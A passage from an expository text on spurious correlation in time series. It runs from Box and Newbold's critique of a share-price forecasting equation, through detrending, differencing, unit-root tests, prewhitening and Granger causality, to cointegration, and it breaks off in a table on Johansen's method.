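They also considered whether subtracting a straight line could itself have created the cross-correlations. An appendix, based on work by the statistician E. M. L. Beale, deals with series that vary independently around a straight line. The fitted line will differ slightly from the true one, but for a series of $N$ values whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error is only of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so what remains after detrending is close to the original noise. As a check, they made four artificial series of 40 values by adding random whole numbers to a rising line, then detrended them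 and calculated their autocorrelations and cross-correlations. The results were jagged, unlike the smooth curves from the economic data, so they concluded that detrending had not produced those curves.

At the meeting, James Durbin, co-inventor of the Durbin–Watson statistic, asked whether the equations allowed for autocorrelated errors. He also warned that two unrelated, slowly oscillating series can appear highly correlated if one is shifted in time until they match best. J. P. Burman of the Bank of England pointed out that most of the equations used only 40 or 50 quarters of data, which covered about three cycles of 16 to 20 quarters each. D. E. Barton had worked with Gomme on an earlier version of the data and had found that the share index's previous two values predicted it as well as the other series did.

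The authors told Barton that they wanted to predict major turning points and so had not pursued equations based on the index's own past. They didn't answer Durbin's question about the errors. When critics objected that the equations had no economic theory behind them, the authors replied that by this standard Kepler should not have published his laws of planetary motion. Morgan (1969), a colleague at the firm, wrote in *Economic Models and the U.K. Paper Industry* that the critics had disputed the approach but not the evidence or the relationships.

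### Letting the errors be autocorrelated

Box and Newbold (1971), in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, did dispute the relationships. They kept the same variables and delays but dropped the assumption that the equation's errors were independent from quarter to quarter. If $n_t$ is the error in quarter $t$, their main alternative was

$$n_t - n_{t-1} = a_t - \theta a_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is white noise. With $\theta = 1$ the errors are independent, as Coen and colleagues had assumed. With $\theta = 0$ they form a random walk. Box and Newbold estimated $\theta$ together with the other coefficients and got −0.06, with a standard error of 0.15. The errors were almost exactly a random walk.

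They also tried assuming that part of each quarter's error carries over to the next. The table shows the estimates under each assumption, with standard errors in brackets.

| Assumed errors | Car production | Commodity prices | Variance of unexplained shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00047 (0.00004) | −6.13 (0.62) | 497 |
| Random walk plus noise ($\theta$ estimated) | 0.00016 (0.00009) | −1.16 (1.18) | 321 |
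| Carry-over from one quarter | 0.00018 (0.00009) | −1.87 (1.18) | 298 |
| Carry-over from two quarters | 0.00017 (0.00009) | −1.76 (1.22) | 299 |
| Pure random walk | 0.00017 (0.00008) | −1.27 (1.17) | 315 |

Without the assumption of independence, the car coefficient shrank to little more than a third of its original size and its standard error doubled. In the main alternative, the car coefficient was 1.78 standard errors from zero and the commodity coefficient was about one standard error from zero. If car production had no effect, a coefficient at least 1.78 standard errors from zero would occur about 8% of the time. Because car production was chosen from 18 series at many possible delays, this result is not evidence of a relationship.

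How the errors behave determines what counts as new evidence. If they are independent, every quarter in which car production and share prices are both above average is a separate confirmation of the relationship. If they form a random walk, the evidence has to come from whether a rise in car production is followed by a rise in share prices six quarters later, and there was little sign of this.

The original equation failed the Durbin–Watson test, while the alternatives passed, so a routine check of the errors would have exposed the problem. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, reported that Lars Pallesen had since reanalysed the data in a doctoral thesis, using a Bayesian method that did not fix the amount of carry-over in advance. The estimates for both cars and commodities again changed sharply when the errors were allowed to be autocorrelated.

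### Ten pairs of random walks

Box and Newbold then applied the original method to series they knew were unrelated. They took five columns of 50 numbers from a published table of random numbers and used the running totals as five independent random walks, which gave ten pairs. They subtracted a straight line from each walk, as Coen and colleagues had done, and looked for the delay at which each pair had its largest cross-correlation.

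Those correlations ranged in size from 0.35 to 0.79, and eight of the ten were between 0.42 and 0.54. When Box and Newbold regressed one walk on the other at each pair's best delay, all ten relationships were "significant" at the 5% level. They also plotted one pair at its best delay, and the two lines appeared to rise and fall together.

Beale's calculation was correct, but it applied to the wrong kind of series. If a series varies independently around a straight line, subtracting the line leaves independent noise, but a random walk still wanders after a line is subtracted. The artificial series in the 1969 paper did not wander in this way, so their jagged cross-correlations showed only that detrending does little harm to independent noise.

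Unrelated random walks have smooth cross-correlations for a simple reason. Moving one walk by a quarter pairs each of its values with a neighbour of its previous partner, and neighbouring values of a random walk are nearly the same. The correlation at a delay of six quarters must therefore be close to the correlations at five and seven. Box and Newbold made this exact. Let $C_k$ be the covariance between the levels of two walks at a delay of $k$ quarters, and $C^*_k$ the covariance between their steps. Multiplying out the products of the steps gives, apart from small effects at the ends of the sample,

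$$C_{k+1} - 2C_k + C_{k-1} \approx -C^*_k$$

For independent random walks, the $C^*_k$ are close to white noise. The equation gives the covariances between levels by summing the $C^*_k$ twice. The first running total is a random walk, and the second is smoother still. The curve of cross-correlations will therefore wander in long, gentle waves even when the series are unrelated and have been detrended, so its smoothness does not rule out an artefact.

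The cross-correlations are large partly because of the variance inflation in Kendall's formula, which Box and Newbold thought could have made the published standard errors about ten times too small. Searching for the best delay makes the correlations larger still. Three business cycles produce only a few broad bumps, which are easy to line up when an analyst can adjust the height, scale, slope and timing of the two curves.

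Box and Newbold also calculated the cross-correlations in the other direction, which the 1969 paper had not shown for this pair, and found even larger values. By the original reasoning, share prices could forecast car production, which they thought at least as plausible as the reverse.

### The regression against the last value

Box and Newbold also compared the regression's forecasts with the last-value baseline. Starting at the end of 1963, they fitted the regression to the data up to that point, forecast one to six quarters ahead, then moved forward a quarter and repeated this until late 1967. The table gives the mean squared errors. The number of forecasts falls from 16 at one quarter ahead to 11 at six because the later starting points have fewer than six quarters left to predict.

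| Quarters ahead | Number of forecasts | Regression | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 969 | 386 |
| 2 | 15 | 1,164 | 894 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,264 | 1,301 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,279 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,274 | 739 |
| 6 | 11 | 1,500 | 375 |

The regression did about 3% better than the last-value forecast three quarters ahead, and the two were almost level at four. The last-value forecast did better at the other horizons, by a wide margin at one, five and six quarters.

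There are very few forecasts, and they overlap. Four years contain fewer than three separate six-quarter stretches. The last-value forecast was also lucky at six quarters ahead. On a random walk, its mean squared error would have risen from 386 at one quarter to about 2,300 at six, but the index finished most six-quarter stretches close to where it had started. The regression was unlucky at one quarter ahead, where its miss in the last quarter of 1967 probably accounts for about half of its total squared error. Even without that miss, the last-value forecast would probably have been more accurate.

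A better test of the regression is to compare its forecast errors with those implied by its original fit. The variance of its errors in the original sample was 497, so if the relationship had been real and stable, its forecasts should have had a mean squared error of roughly 500 at every distance. They would then have been less accurate than the last value one quarter ahead, when the latest price is still a good guide, and normally more accurate at longer distances. The actual errors were two to three times as large as the fit implied.

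## Removing trends before looking for a relationship

Subtracting a straight line from each series, as Coen and colleagues did, can leave unrelated random walks looking related. Every method of removing a trend assumes something about how the trend arose, and a wrong assumption can hide a real relationship or create a false one.

### Subtracting a fitted trend

To detrend a series, an analyst fits a function of time, usually a straight line, by least squares and keeps the deviations from it. This works well if the trend is deterministic and the fitted function has the right shape. In the earlier example of two products competing for shelf space, detrending would change the correlation from about +0.80 to about −0.9, the true correlation between the noise terms.

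Adding time to a regression as a predictor has the same effect as detrending both series first. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated 10,000 pairs of unrelated series, each a rising line plus independent noise, with 100 observations. Regressing one series on the other gave a significant result for every pair. Adding time as a predictor reduced the false-positive rate to 5%.

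If the trend bends partway through, fitting a straight line leaves a large V-shaped deviation in each series, and these deviations can correlate too. Wu and colleagues removed such false relationships by adding a term for the bend, but their simulations assumed that the analyst knew when it happened. LibreTexts' *Eliminating Trend Components* describes a more flexible alternative, subtracting a moving average. A moving average can follow a curved trend, but one centred on each date uses later values, which a forecaster doesn't have. A short averaging window also removes slow movements that may be part of a real relationship.

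Detrending fails badly on random walks. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that a detrended random walk appears to have a cycle lasting about 0.83 of the sample length. The apparent cycle would be about 40 months long in 48 months of data and about 400 months long in 480, though it is not real in either case. A random walk has swings of every length, and the longest are the largest. Subtracting the fitted line removes swings too long to fit in the sample, so the largest one left is roughly a single wave across the whole period.

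A trend line fitted to a random walk can also look convincing. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk without drift on time gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44 at any sample length. They also found that pairs of detrended random walks correlate spuriously. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that the estimated slope shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but its $t$-statistic grows with the square root of the sample length. For 100 weeks of a random walk whose steps have variance 1, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of 0.11 across samples, while the usual formula typically gives a standard error of about 0.009. A significant slope is therefore not evidence that detrending is appropriate.

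### Taking changes

Differencing replaces each level with its change from the previous date. On a random walk, this recovers the independent steps. The method assumes that shocks change the level permanently. If the series is instead a straight line plus independent noise, differencing removes the trend, but an unusually high week produces a large rise followed by a large fall. Ord, Hayya and Chan (1977) showed in *A Note on Trend Removal Methods* that the changes have an autocorrelation of −0.5 at a lag of one. They also showed that differencing exaggerates fast movements and weakens slow ones, while detrending a random walk does the opposite.

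The negative autocorrelation increases false positives only moderately. If two unrelated series both have it, the variance of their correlation rises by half, and a test at the 5% level gives false positives about 11% of the time.

Losing slow movements can do more harm. Suppose the number of tourists in a town rises and falls in a smooth wave over 52 weeks, moving the weekly sales of two products up to 10 units above and below their averages. Each product's sales also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The wave has a variance of 50 and the noise 25, so the two products' sales have a correlation of $50/75 = 0.67$. Differencing multiplies the height of a wave that lasts $P$ weeks by $2\sin(\pi/P)$, which is 0.12 here. This reduces the variance of the wave to 0.73, while the variance of the noise doubles to 50. The weekly changes in sales therefore have a correlation of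 only 0.014, which is too small to detect even with 20 years of data.

Measurement error causes similar trouble. Two shops' true sales might follow exactly the same random walk, with steps of variance 1, while their records contain independent errors that also have variance 1. Each recorded weekly change would then contain one step and two errors, so the two shops' changes would have a correlation of only $1/(1+2) = 0.33$. Taking changes over ten weeks instead of one would raise it to $10/(10+2) = 0.83$, because the steps accumulate and the errors don't. However, ten-week changes must either overlap or be far fewer in number.

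Until a better procedure was available, Granger and Newbold recommended differencing every strongly autocorrelated variable, but they denied that this was a "universal sure-fire solution". They argued that each new observation in a smooth series adds little information because it is so close to the previous one, whereas each new change is nearly independent of the last. They suggested building models in levels and models in changes and interpreting the results together. They doubted that differencing, adding the series' own past value or assuming a simple pattern of autocorrelated errors would completely solve the problem.

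In their simulations, the Durbin–Watson statistic for the changes in random walks plus noise averaged about 2.5 instead of 2, a useful warning sign of too much differencing. An analyst who sees this can model the leftover autocorrelation. By contrast, the false cycle in a detrended random walk is easy to mistake for a business cycle. Differencing is usually the safer choice when the kind of trend is uncertain and the aim is to avoid false relationships.

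### Tests for the kind of trend

Unit-root tests are meant to distinguish the two kinds of trend. A series has a unit root if it contains a random-walk component, so that part of every shock is permanent. The name comes from the coefficient on the previous value, which is 1 in a random walk.

The Dickey–Fuller test regresses the change in a series on its previous level:

$$y_t-y_{t-1} = \alpha+\gamma y_{t-1}+v_t$$

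The coefficient $\gamma$ is zero in a random walk, where the level does not help predict the next change, and negative in a stationary series, where high levels tend to precede falls. Analysts usually add earlier changes to the equation to account for autocorrelation, and a time term if the alternative is a series that varies around a line. They reject the null hypothesis of a unit root only if the estimate of $\gamma$ is far enough below zero.

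The $t$-statistic has to meet a stricter threshold than usual because a short random walk often appears to return to its average. In large samples, the 5% threshold is about −2.86, or −3.41 if the regression includes a time term, compared with −1.65 for an ordinary one-sided test.

The KPSS test, which takes its name from the initials of its four authors, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary. The analyst subtracts the average (or a fitted line) and calculates the running total $S_t$ of the deviations. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel, so the running total stays small. A random walk spends long periods on one side of its average, so the total becomes large. The test statistic for $T$ observations is

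$$\frac{1}{T^2s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t^2$$

where $s^2$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for autocorrelation. Values above 0.463 reject stationarity around a constant average at the 5% level.

Using both tests gives four possible outcomes, which Amano and van Norden (1992) set out in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* as follows.

| | KPSS rejects stationarity | KPSS does not reject stationarity |
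|---|---|---|
| **Dickey–Fuller does not reject a unit root** | Evidence for a unit root | Data too uninformative to decide |
| **Dickey–Fuller rejects a unit root** | Model probably wrong in some way | Evidence that the series is stationary |

In short samples, these tests have little power, meaning that they seldom reject a false assumption. If a series has a unit root, its carry-over from one period to the next is 1, but 5% of samples of 50 observations will still give an estimate below about 0.73. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects a unit root only if the estimate is below that cut-off, and a stationary series with a carry-over of 0.9 will usually give a higher one. With 200 observations the cut-off is about 0.93, so the test can identify a series with a carry-over of 0.85 as stationary in most samples, but not one with a carry-over of 0.95.

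Amano and van Norden measured the problem with 10,000 simulations of each case, using the Phillips–Perron test, a close relative of Dickey–Fuller. One case was a stationary series of 50 observations with a carry-over of 0.85 and some extra short-term autocorrelation. The test failed to reject a unit root in 92% of samples. The combined procedure wrongly indicated a unit root in only 29%, but was inconclusive in more than 60%.

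The tests can also miss a random walk that is present. In another case, the series combined a random walk with noise that had 20 times the variance of each step. With 100 observations, the Phillips–Perron test classified 99% of these series as stationary. Adding the KPSS test reduced this to 28%.

In *Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series*, DeJong, Nankervis and colleagues concluded that it was premature to treat unit roots as an established feature of economic data. In *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt similarly argued that the usual failure to reject a unit root might only mean that economic series contain little information about whether one is present.

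Better tests help to some extent. In *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock developed a version of the Dickey–Fuller test with substantially more power when the average or trend is unknown. Spanos (2024) argues in *The Unit-Root Revolution Revisited* that the low power comes from how econometricians specify these models.

But without further assumptions, no test can always distinguish a series with a unit root from a stationary one. Cochrane (1991) points out in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* that any series with a unit root is the sum of a stationary series and a random walk, and that the random walk can be arbitrarily small. If its steps are small enough, no sample of a given length will reveal it. This matters less if the analyst only wants to avoid false correlations. A stationary series with a carry-over of 0.9 also produces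 false positives about half the time, so the analyst has to deal with autocorrelation whether or not the series has a unit root.

### Prewhitening

Prewhitening removes everything in a series that its own past could have predicted. Granger and Newbold were considering this method when they published their simulations. They reasoned that a series has one part that its own history explains and another that it doesn't, and that related series are needed only to explain the second part. Larry Haugh published a formal version in 1976:

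1. Difference each series if it appears to have a stochastic trend.
2. Fit a model to each series' own past, and check that the residuals, the part the model failed to predict, have no remaining autocorrelation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals at each delay.
4. Compare each correlation with $\pm 2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of residuals.

The simple threshold in the last step works because the residuals are approximately white noise, so each date provides nearly independent evidence.

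Suppose a shop sells 100, 110, 118 and 119 printers in four successive months. The changes are 10, 8 and 1. If 80% of each change normally carries over to the next, the model predicts changes of 8 and 6.4 in the last two months. The residuals are $8-8=0$ and $1-6.4=-5.4$. In the final month, sales are at their highest and still growing, but by much less than the model predicted from the previous change.

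Suppose the analyst has 100 months of data on printers and on an unrelated product, umbrellas, whose changes have the same carry-over of 0.8. With $n=100$, the threshold is ±0.2. The table shows how often a correlation would cross it by chance.

| Correlation between | Standard deviation of $r$ | Chance of crossing ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | About 0.5 | Roughly three-quarters or more |
| Changes | 0.21 | About 35% |
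| Residuals | 0.10 | About 5% |

The changes are stationary, but they are autocorrelated enough to mislead. Prewhitening also makes real relationships easier to see. If the example used ink instead of umbrellas, unexpected printer sales might have a correlation of 0.5 with unexpected ink sales three months later. The changes would then have correlations of 0.32, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32 at delays of one to five months, because each shock affects several later changes. The peak would be only 2.3 standard deviations from zero, and the real delay would be hard to identify. After prewhitening, the residuals would have a correlation of 0.50 at three months, five standard deviations from zero, and none at any other delay.

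The ±0.2 threshold applies to a single delay chosen in advance. An analyst who checks 20 delays between unrelated series has about a 60% chance of finding at least one correlation beyond it. Haugh's overall test avoids this by adding up the squared correlations and multiplying the sum by $n$. For 20 delays, the result must exceed 31.4 to be significant at the 5% level.

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins used a different version to study how an input affects an output. They fitted a model to the input only, then used that model to filter both series. Since the filtered input is white noise, its correlation with the filtered output at each delay is proportional to the input's effect at that delay. This works if the output doesn't also affect the input.

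Prewhitening relies on the single-series models being right. Harris (2021) objects in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* that prewhitening requires stationary linear models to fit accurately, which is often untrue or impossible to demonstrate. Like differencing, prewhitening can also make a relationship that operates over years almost invisible in monthly surprises.

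### Granger causality

Under a definition Clive Granger proposed in 1969, one series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. This isn't causation in the ordinary sense. Weather forecasts, for example, Granger-cause rain without producing it. In the earlier storm example, last week's battery sales correlated with this week's umbrella sales but did not Granger-cause them.

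The standard test compares two regressions. The first predicts $y$ from its own last $p$ values, and the second adds the last $p$ values of $x$. If the sums of their squared errors are $SSR_0$ and $SSR_1$, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(SSR_0-SSR_1)/p}{SSR_1/(n-2p-1)}$$

Suppose a regression uses 100 usable weeks and two past values of each series, and adding the two past values of $x$ reduces the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 900. Then $F = 50/9.47 = 5.3$, well above the 5% threshold of about 3.1. The test fits and compares the models on the same data, so a forecaster still needs an out-of-sample test.

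Because the regression includes the past of $y$, it is less likely than a simple regression between levels to find a false relationship. If both series are independent random walks, last week's $y$ accounts for most of the trend and leaves errors close to white noise. However, $F$ generally doesn't follow its usual distribution, and the test gives too many false positives. Differencing both series first solves this if their levels are unrelated, but it discards useful information if the series are cointegrated.

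In 1995, Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto proposed a way to test series in levels without first deciding whether they are cointegrated. The analyst chooses the number of past values $p$, then adds one more past value of every series, or two if any series would have to be differenced twice to become stationary. The test covers only the coefficients on the first $p$ past values of $x$.

A little algebra shows why this works. With $p=1$ and one extra past value,

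$$\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2} = \beta_1(x_{t-1}-x_{t-2})+(\beta_1+\beta_2)x_{t-2}$$

The coefficient of interest, $\beta_1$, now multiplies a change, which is stationary, so its estimate behaves in the usual way in large samples. Some power is lost because the analyst has to estimate coefficients that the model doesn't need. The loss can be serious in a short sample with several series.

### Correcting the standard errors

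Another approach leaves the trends in the data and corrects the significance test. The most common correction, which Whitney Newey and Kenneth West introduced in 1987, estimates how strongly the errors correlate over a limited number of lags, $M$, and enlarges the standard error accordingly. It assumes that correlations beyond $M$ are unimportant, but in a random walk they stay important however long the lag. *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend (2019)* explains that the corrected $t$-statistic still grows without limit, in proportion to $\sqrt{n/M}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$.

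The same paper also studies setting $M$ to a fixed share of the sample, such as a fifth. The $t$-statistic then converges to a known distribution, and a test that takes its thresholds from that distribution has the right error rate even for independent random walks. But this holds only for a small, fixed number of predictors. As that number grows, this test also gives false positives more and more often, so it is unreliable for an automated search through hundreds of candidate series.

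Modelling the autocorrelation is often better than correcting for it afterwards. Feasible generalised least squares estimates the carry-over $\rho$ in the regression's errors, then runs the regression on $y_t-\rho y_{t-1}$ and $x_t-\rho x_{t-1}$. This leaves the levels unchanged if $\rho$ is 0 and is the same as differencing if $\rho$ is 1. The data therefore determine how much differencing to do, much as they did when Box and Newbold reanalysed the share-price equation.

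Wu and colleagues compared these methods on unrelated series of 100 observations with deterministic trends and a carry-over of 0.9. All the regressions included time as a predictor. The false-positive rate was over 40% with ordinary standard errors, over 30% with the Newey–West correction and just under 7% with generalised least squares.

McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues on similar grounds that the danger is exaggerated, because a conscientious researcher would notice the autocorrelated residuals and re-estimate the equation. In McCallum's simulations, re-estimating brought the rejection rates very close to their correct values. This is a fair point about careful researchers, but Granger and Newbold found that not all published work is so careful. The correction also doesn't always work so well. When Nelson and Kang tested random walks for a trend, a correction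 of this type removed only part of the bias towards finding one. One difficulty is that in short samples the estimate of $\rho$ tends to be too low, so some autocorrelation remains.

### Comparing a pair with unrelated pairs

An analyst can also test a correlation without a standard error formula by comparing it with correlations between series that cannot be related. These series need the same trends and autocorrelation as the originals, so randomly shuffling the dates fails because it removes both.

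One method is to shift one series in time by many amounts and check whether the correlation at the true alignment is unusually high. Shifting preserves almost all of the autocorrelation, but neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result, so hundreds of shifts may amount to only a handful of independent comparisons. Analysts often wrap the end of the series round to the beginning to avoid losing data. If the series has a trend, this creates a sudden jump in the middle, and the shifted series no longer resemble the original.

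Surrogate series are artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the original. A common way to make one is to break the series down into waves, shift each wave in time by a random amount without changing its size, and add the waves together again. This works for stationary series that a linear model describes well, but not for series with trends, because the method treats the end of the series as if it joined the beginning. The analyst can instead simulate surrogates from a fitted model, such as a random walk with drift, but the result then depends on choosing the right model.

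Repeated experiments offer a much better comparison. Suppose a neuroscientist records an animal's running speed and one neuron's activity in several independent sessions. If the two are related, speed should match the neural activity from the same session better than the activity from other sessions. Harris describes a test that randomly re-pairs the speed and neural recordings across sessions to see how large this difference would be by chance. The test doesn't assume stationarity or linearity. If the animal tires in every session, the mismatched pairs contain the same downward trend as the matched ones, so the trend alone cannot produce a significant result.

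The number of sessions limits how strong the evidence can be. Three sessions can be paired in only six ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 17%. Four sessions can be paired in 24 ways, which lowers the minimum to 4%. Harris also extends the method to control for a third variable. The analyst removes whatever that variable can explain from the neural activity, using recordings of the variable from both sessions being compared. In one of his simulations, removing only the recording from the neuron's own session created a spurious negative relationship. These methods are unavailable for most economic series because each series, such as British share prices, has only one history.

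*Tests of independence for pairs of paths of non-stationary Gaussian processes* (Ernst, Viens and Yan, 2025) proposes tests for a single pair of paths. The tests cover Brownian motion and also fractional Brownian motion, in which the steps remain correlated over long periods, so taking changes does not produce independent observations. The method compares the correlation $r_n$ from $n$ evenly spaced points with the correlation $r_{2n}$ from twice as many points over the same period. Given the two paths, $n(r_n-r_{2n})$ is approximately normal for Brownian motion, with an average and variance that the analyst can calculate from the data. The test rejects independence if the standardised value is too far from zero.

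Although the error rate for independent paths is correct in large samples, the test appears to have a serious weakness. The true correlation between the steps, $\rho$, affects only the variance of the statistic, which is proportional to

$$V_x+V_y-2\rho C_{xy}$$

where $V_x$ and $V_y$ are the variances of the two paths' levels and $C_{xy}$ is their covariance. For related paths, $\rho$ and $C_{xy}$ usually have the same sign, which makes the variance smaller than it would be under independence. The statistic is then closer to zero, and the test is less likely to reject. If $V_x$ and $V_y$ are equal and both $\rho$ and the correlation between the levels are 0.7, the variance is about half of what the test assumes. It would detect the relationship less than 1% of the time, compared with a 5% false-positive rate for independent paths. The paper's simulations check the normal approximation and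 do not measure how often the test detects real relationships. For ordinary random walks, Ernst and colleagues accept that correlating the steps works, and it is also much simpler.

The table matches each kind of trend with a suitable method and the typical result of a wrong choice.

| Kind of trend | Suitable method | Typical error if misapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus stationary noise | Detrend, or include time as a predictor | Differencing adds negative autocorrelation, magnifies noise and hides slow relationships |
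| Line with a bend | Detrend with the bend included | A single straight line leaves large deviations that can correlate |
| Random walk, with or without drift | Difference | Detrending leaves a false cycle and false correlations |
| Random walk plus measurement noise | Difference, then prewhiten | Plain changes weaken real correlations and give too many false positives |
| No trend, but strong autocorrelation | Prewhiten, or model the errors | Ordinary significance tests treat repeated information as new |
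| Stochastic trend shared by both series | Test for cointegration | Differencing discards the relationship between the levels |

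## The case for keeping shared trends

Some economists resisted Granger and Newbold's advice to difference strongly autocorrelated series because they thought that some trends were linked. If national consumption and income had unrelated trends, for example, saving could grow or shrink without limit. Lawrence Klein had argued in 1953 that several economic ratios, including consumption to income, were roughly constant. An analyst who keeps only the changes in each series loses information about such ratios.

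David Hendry made this objection in 1977. He pointed to Denis Sargan's 1964 model of British wages, in which the change in wages depended partly on how far real wages had previously been from a target. In a paper with Gordon Anderson, Hendry also wrote that "there are ways to achieve stationarity other than blanket differencing". According to Castle and Hendry's *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, Granger then doubted that a combination of two series with stochastic trends could be stationary. He tried to prove it was impossible, but instead found the conditions under which it happens.

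### Two prices that share a trend

A series is integrated of order $d$ if it becomes stationary after differencing $d$ times, so a random walk is integrated of order one. *Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) defines a group of series as cointegrated of order $(d, b)$ if each is integrated of order $d$ and some weighted combination of them is integrated of order $d-b$, where $b>0$. The weights cannot all be zero. In most applications $d$ and $b$ are both 1, so each series has a stochastic trend but the combination is stationary. For two series, this means that $y_t-\beta x_t$ is stationary for some $\beta$. Two unrelated random walks have no such $\beta$, because every combination of them still contains a random walk.

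Suppose merchants trade the same wheat in two ports. Port A is the larger market, and its price $a_t$ is a random walk. Port B's price $b_t$ equals port A's price plus a gap $g_t$, and half of each week's gap carries over to the next week:

$$a_t = a_{t-1}+e_t, \qquad b_t = a_t+g_t, \qquad g_t = 0.5\,g_{t-1}+v_t$$

The shocks $e_t$ and $v_t$ are independent white noise with variance 1. Both prices wander without limit, but $b_t-a_t$ is stationary, so the prices are cointegrated with $\beta=1$. The gap also helps to predict port B's price, because the equations imply that

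$$b_t-b_{t-1} = -0.5\,(b_{t-1}-a_{t-1})+e_t+v_t$$

If wheat costs 4 more in port B than in port A, its price in port B will fall by 2 on average over the next week, because merchants will ship wheat there to sell at the higher price.

Regressing port B's price changes on port A's changes in the same week would give a coefficient of 1, which reflects a real relationship. But the regression would also imply that everything else that moves port B's price has a permanent effect, so the two prices could drift arbitrarily far apart. Adding past changes doesn't solve this problem, because they don't show how far apart the prices are now. If both prices rose by 1 last week, the expected change in port B's price is 0 if the two prices are now equal, but −2 if port B's is 4 higher.

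The last-value forecast of port B's price has a mean squared error of 2.33. The best forecast from last week's changes in both prices lowers this to 2.25, and a forecast from the current gap between the prices lowers it to 2.00. Last week's changes therefore give only a quarter of the improvement available from the gap. Adding changes from earlier weeks would recover more, but the forecaster would have to estimate many coefficients to replace a single number, the gap.

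### The error-correction model

The equation for port B is a simple error-correction model. With $\Delta$ for the change in a series, a more general version is

$$\Delta y_t = c+\alpha\,(y_{t-1}-\beta x_{t-1}-\mu)+\gamma\,\Delta x_{t-1}+\delta\,\Delta y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\beta$ is the long-run relationship between the levels. If $\beta$ is 1, a permanent rise of 10 in $x$ eventually goes with a rise of 10 in $y$.
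- $\mu$ is the equilibrium mean, the average of $y-\beta x$. It would be 3 if transport costs normally made wheat 3 more expensive in port B.
- $\alpha$ is the speed of adjustment, −0.5 in the wheat example. If it is zero, $y$ does not respond to the gap.
- $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are short-run effects of recent changes, which can be very different from the long-run relationship.
- $c$ allows for steady growth, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the new shock.

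If the series are cointegrated, every term in the equation is stationary, so the usual tests of $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are valid in large samples once the analyst knows $\beta$ or has a good estimate of it. A regression in changes alone is the same equation without the $\alpha$ term.

There is a similar equation for $\Delta x_t$, with its own speed of adjustment. Engle and Granger proved that cointegrated series always have an error-correction model, and that series with stochastic trends are cointegrated if they follow such a model. At least one series must respond to the gap, because otherwise nothing would keep them together. At least one must therefore Granger-cause the other. In the wheat example, port A's price Granger-causes port B's, but not the reverse.

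### Testing for cointegration

The Engle–Granger test has two steps, which the analyst takes after checking that each series has a unit root and that its changes do not:

1. Regress the level of one series on the level of the other by least squares and keep the residuals, which estimate the gap.
2. Apply a Dickey–Fuller test to the residuals. If it rejects a unit root, conclude that the series are cointegrated.

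The regression in step 1 is the same one that produces spurious results for unrelated random walks, and its $t$-statistic is just as misleading. To tell whether the relationship is real, the analyst has to check the residuals. If it is real, the error in the estimate of $\beta$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, though bias can still matter in short samples. The estimate improves this quickly because any value other than the true one would leave part of the stochastic trend in the residuals and greatly increase their variance. The analyst can then use the residuals as the gap in an error-correction model.

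Step 2 needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary Dickey–Fuller test. If the series are unrelated, the residuals have a unit root for any value of $\beta$. But least squares estimation sets $\beta$ to make them vary as little as possible, so they tend to look stationary. Engle and Granger simulated 10,000 pairs of independent random walks with 100 observations and found a 5% threshold of −3.37, compared with about −2.9 for a single series. Adding more series gives least squares more coefficients to adjust, so a University of Warwick handout recommends James MacKinnon's thresholds, which depend on the number of variables. If theory supplies $\beta$, as it does for two prices of the same wheat, the analyst can test the gap with the ordinary thresholds.

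Like other unit-root tests, this one often misses cointegration when the gap between the series closes slowly. In Engle and Granger's simulations with 100 observations, it detected cointegration in 59% of samples when 80% of the gap carried over to the next period, but in only 15% when 90% did. A version that allows for further autocorrelation detected it in 31% and 11% of samples. Engle and Granger still recommended that version because its threshold hardly changed when the series had more complicated short-run movements.

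Engle and Granger's results for American data were mixed. Wages and consumer prices both rose strongly from the 1950s to the 1970s, but they found no cointegration between the two series, although they noted that adding a third series such as productivity might change this. Short-term and long-term interest rates appeared to be cointegrated. Consumption and income also appeared to be cointegrated between 1947 and 1981, but less clearly. The simple test gave −4.3, well beyond its threshold, while the version with extra lags gave −3.1, just short of its threshold of −3.17. In the error-correction model, consumption closed about 14% of the gap each quarter, while income showed no clear response.

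### Several series at once

With more than two series, there may be several cointegrating relationships, and a single regression cannot separate them. Prices in three ports that share one random walk, for example, have two independent stationary gaps. Søren Johansen's method estimates all the relationships together. It starts from a vector autoregression in this form:

$$\Delta z_t = \pi+\Pi z_{t-1}+\Gamma\,\Delta z_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

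Here $z_t$ lists the values of $n$ series at time $t$, and the matrix $\Pi$ contains the effect of each series' previous level on the change in each series. The rank of $\Pi$ is the number of independent combinations of levels that affect the changes.

| Rank of $\Pi$ | What it implies | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cointegration | Changes only |
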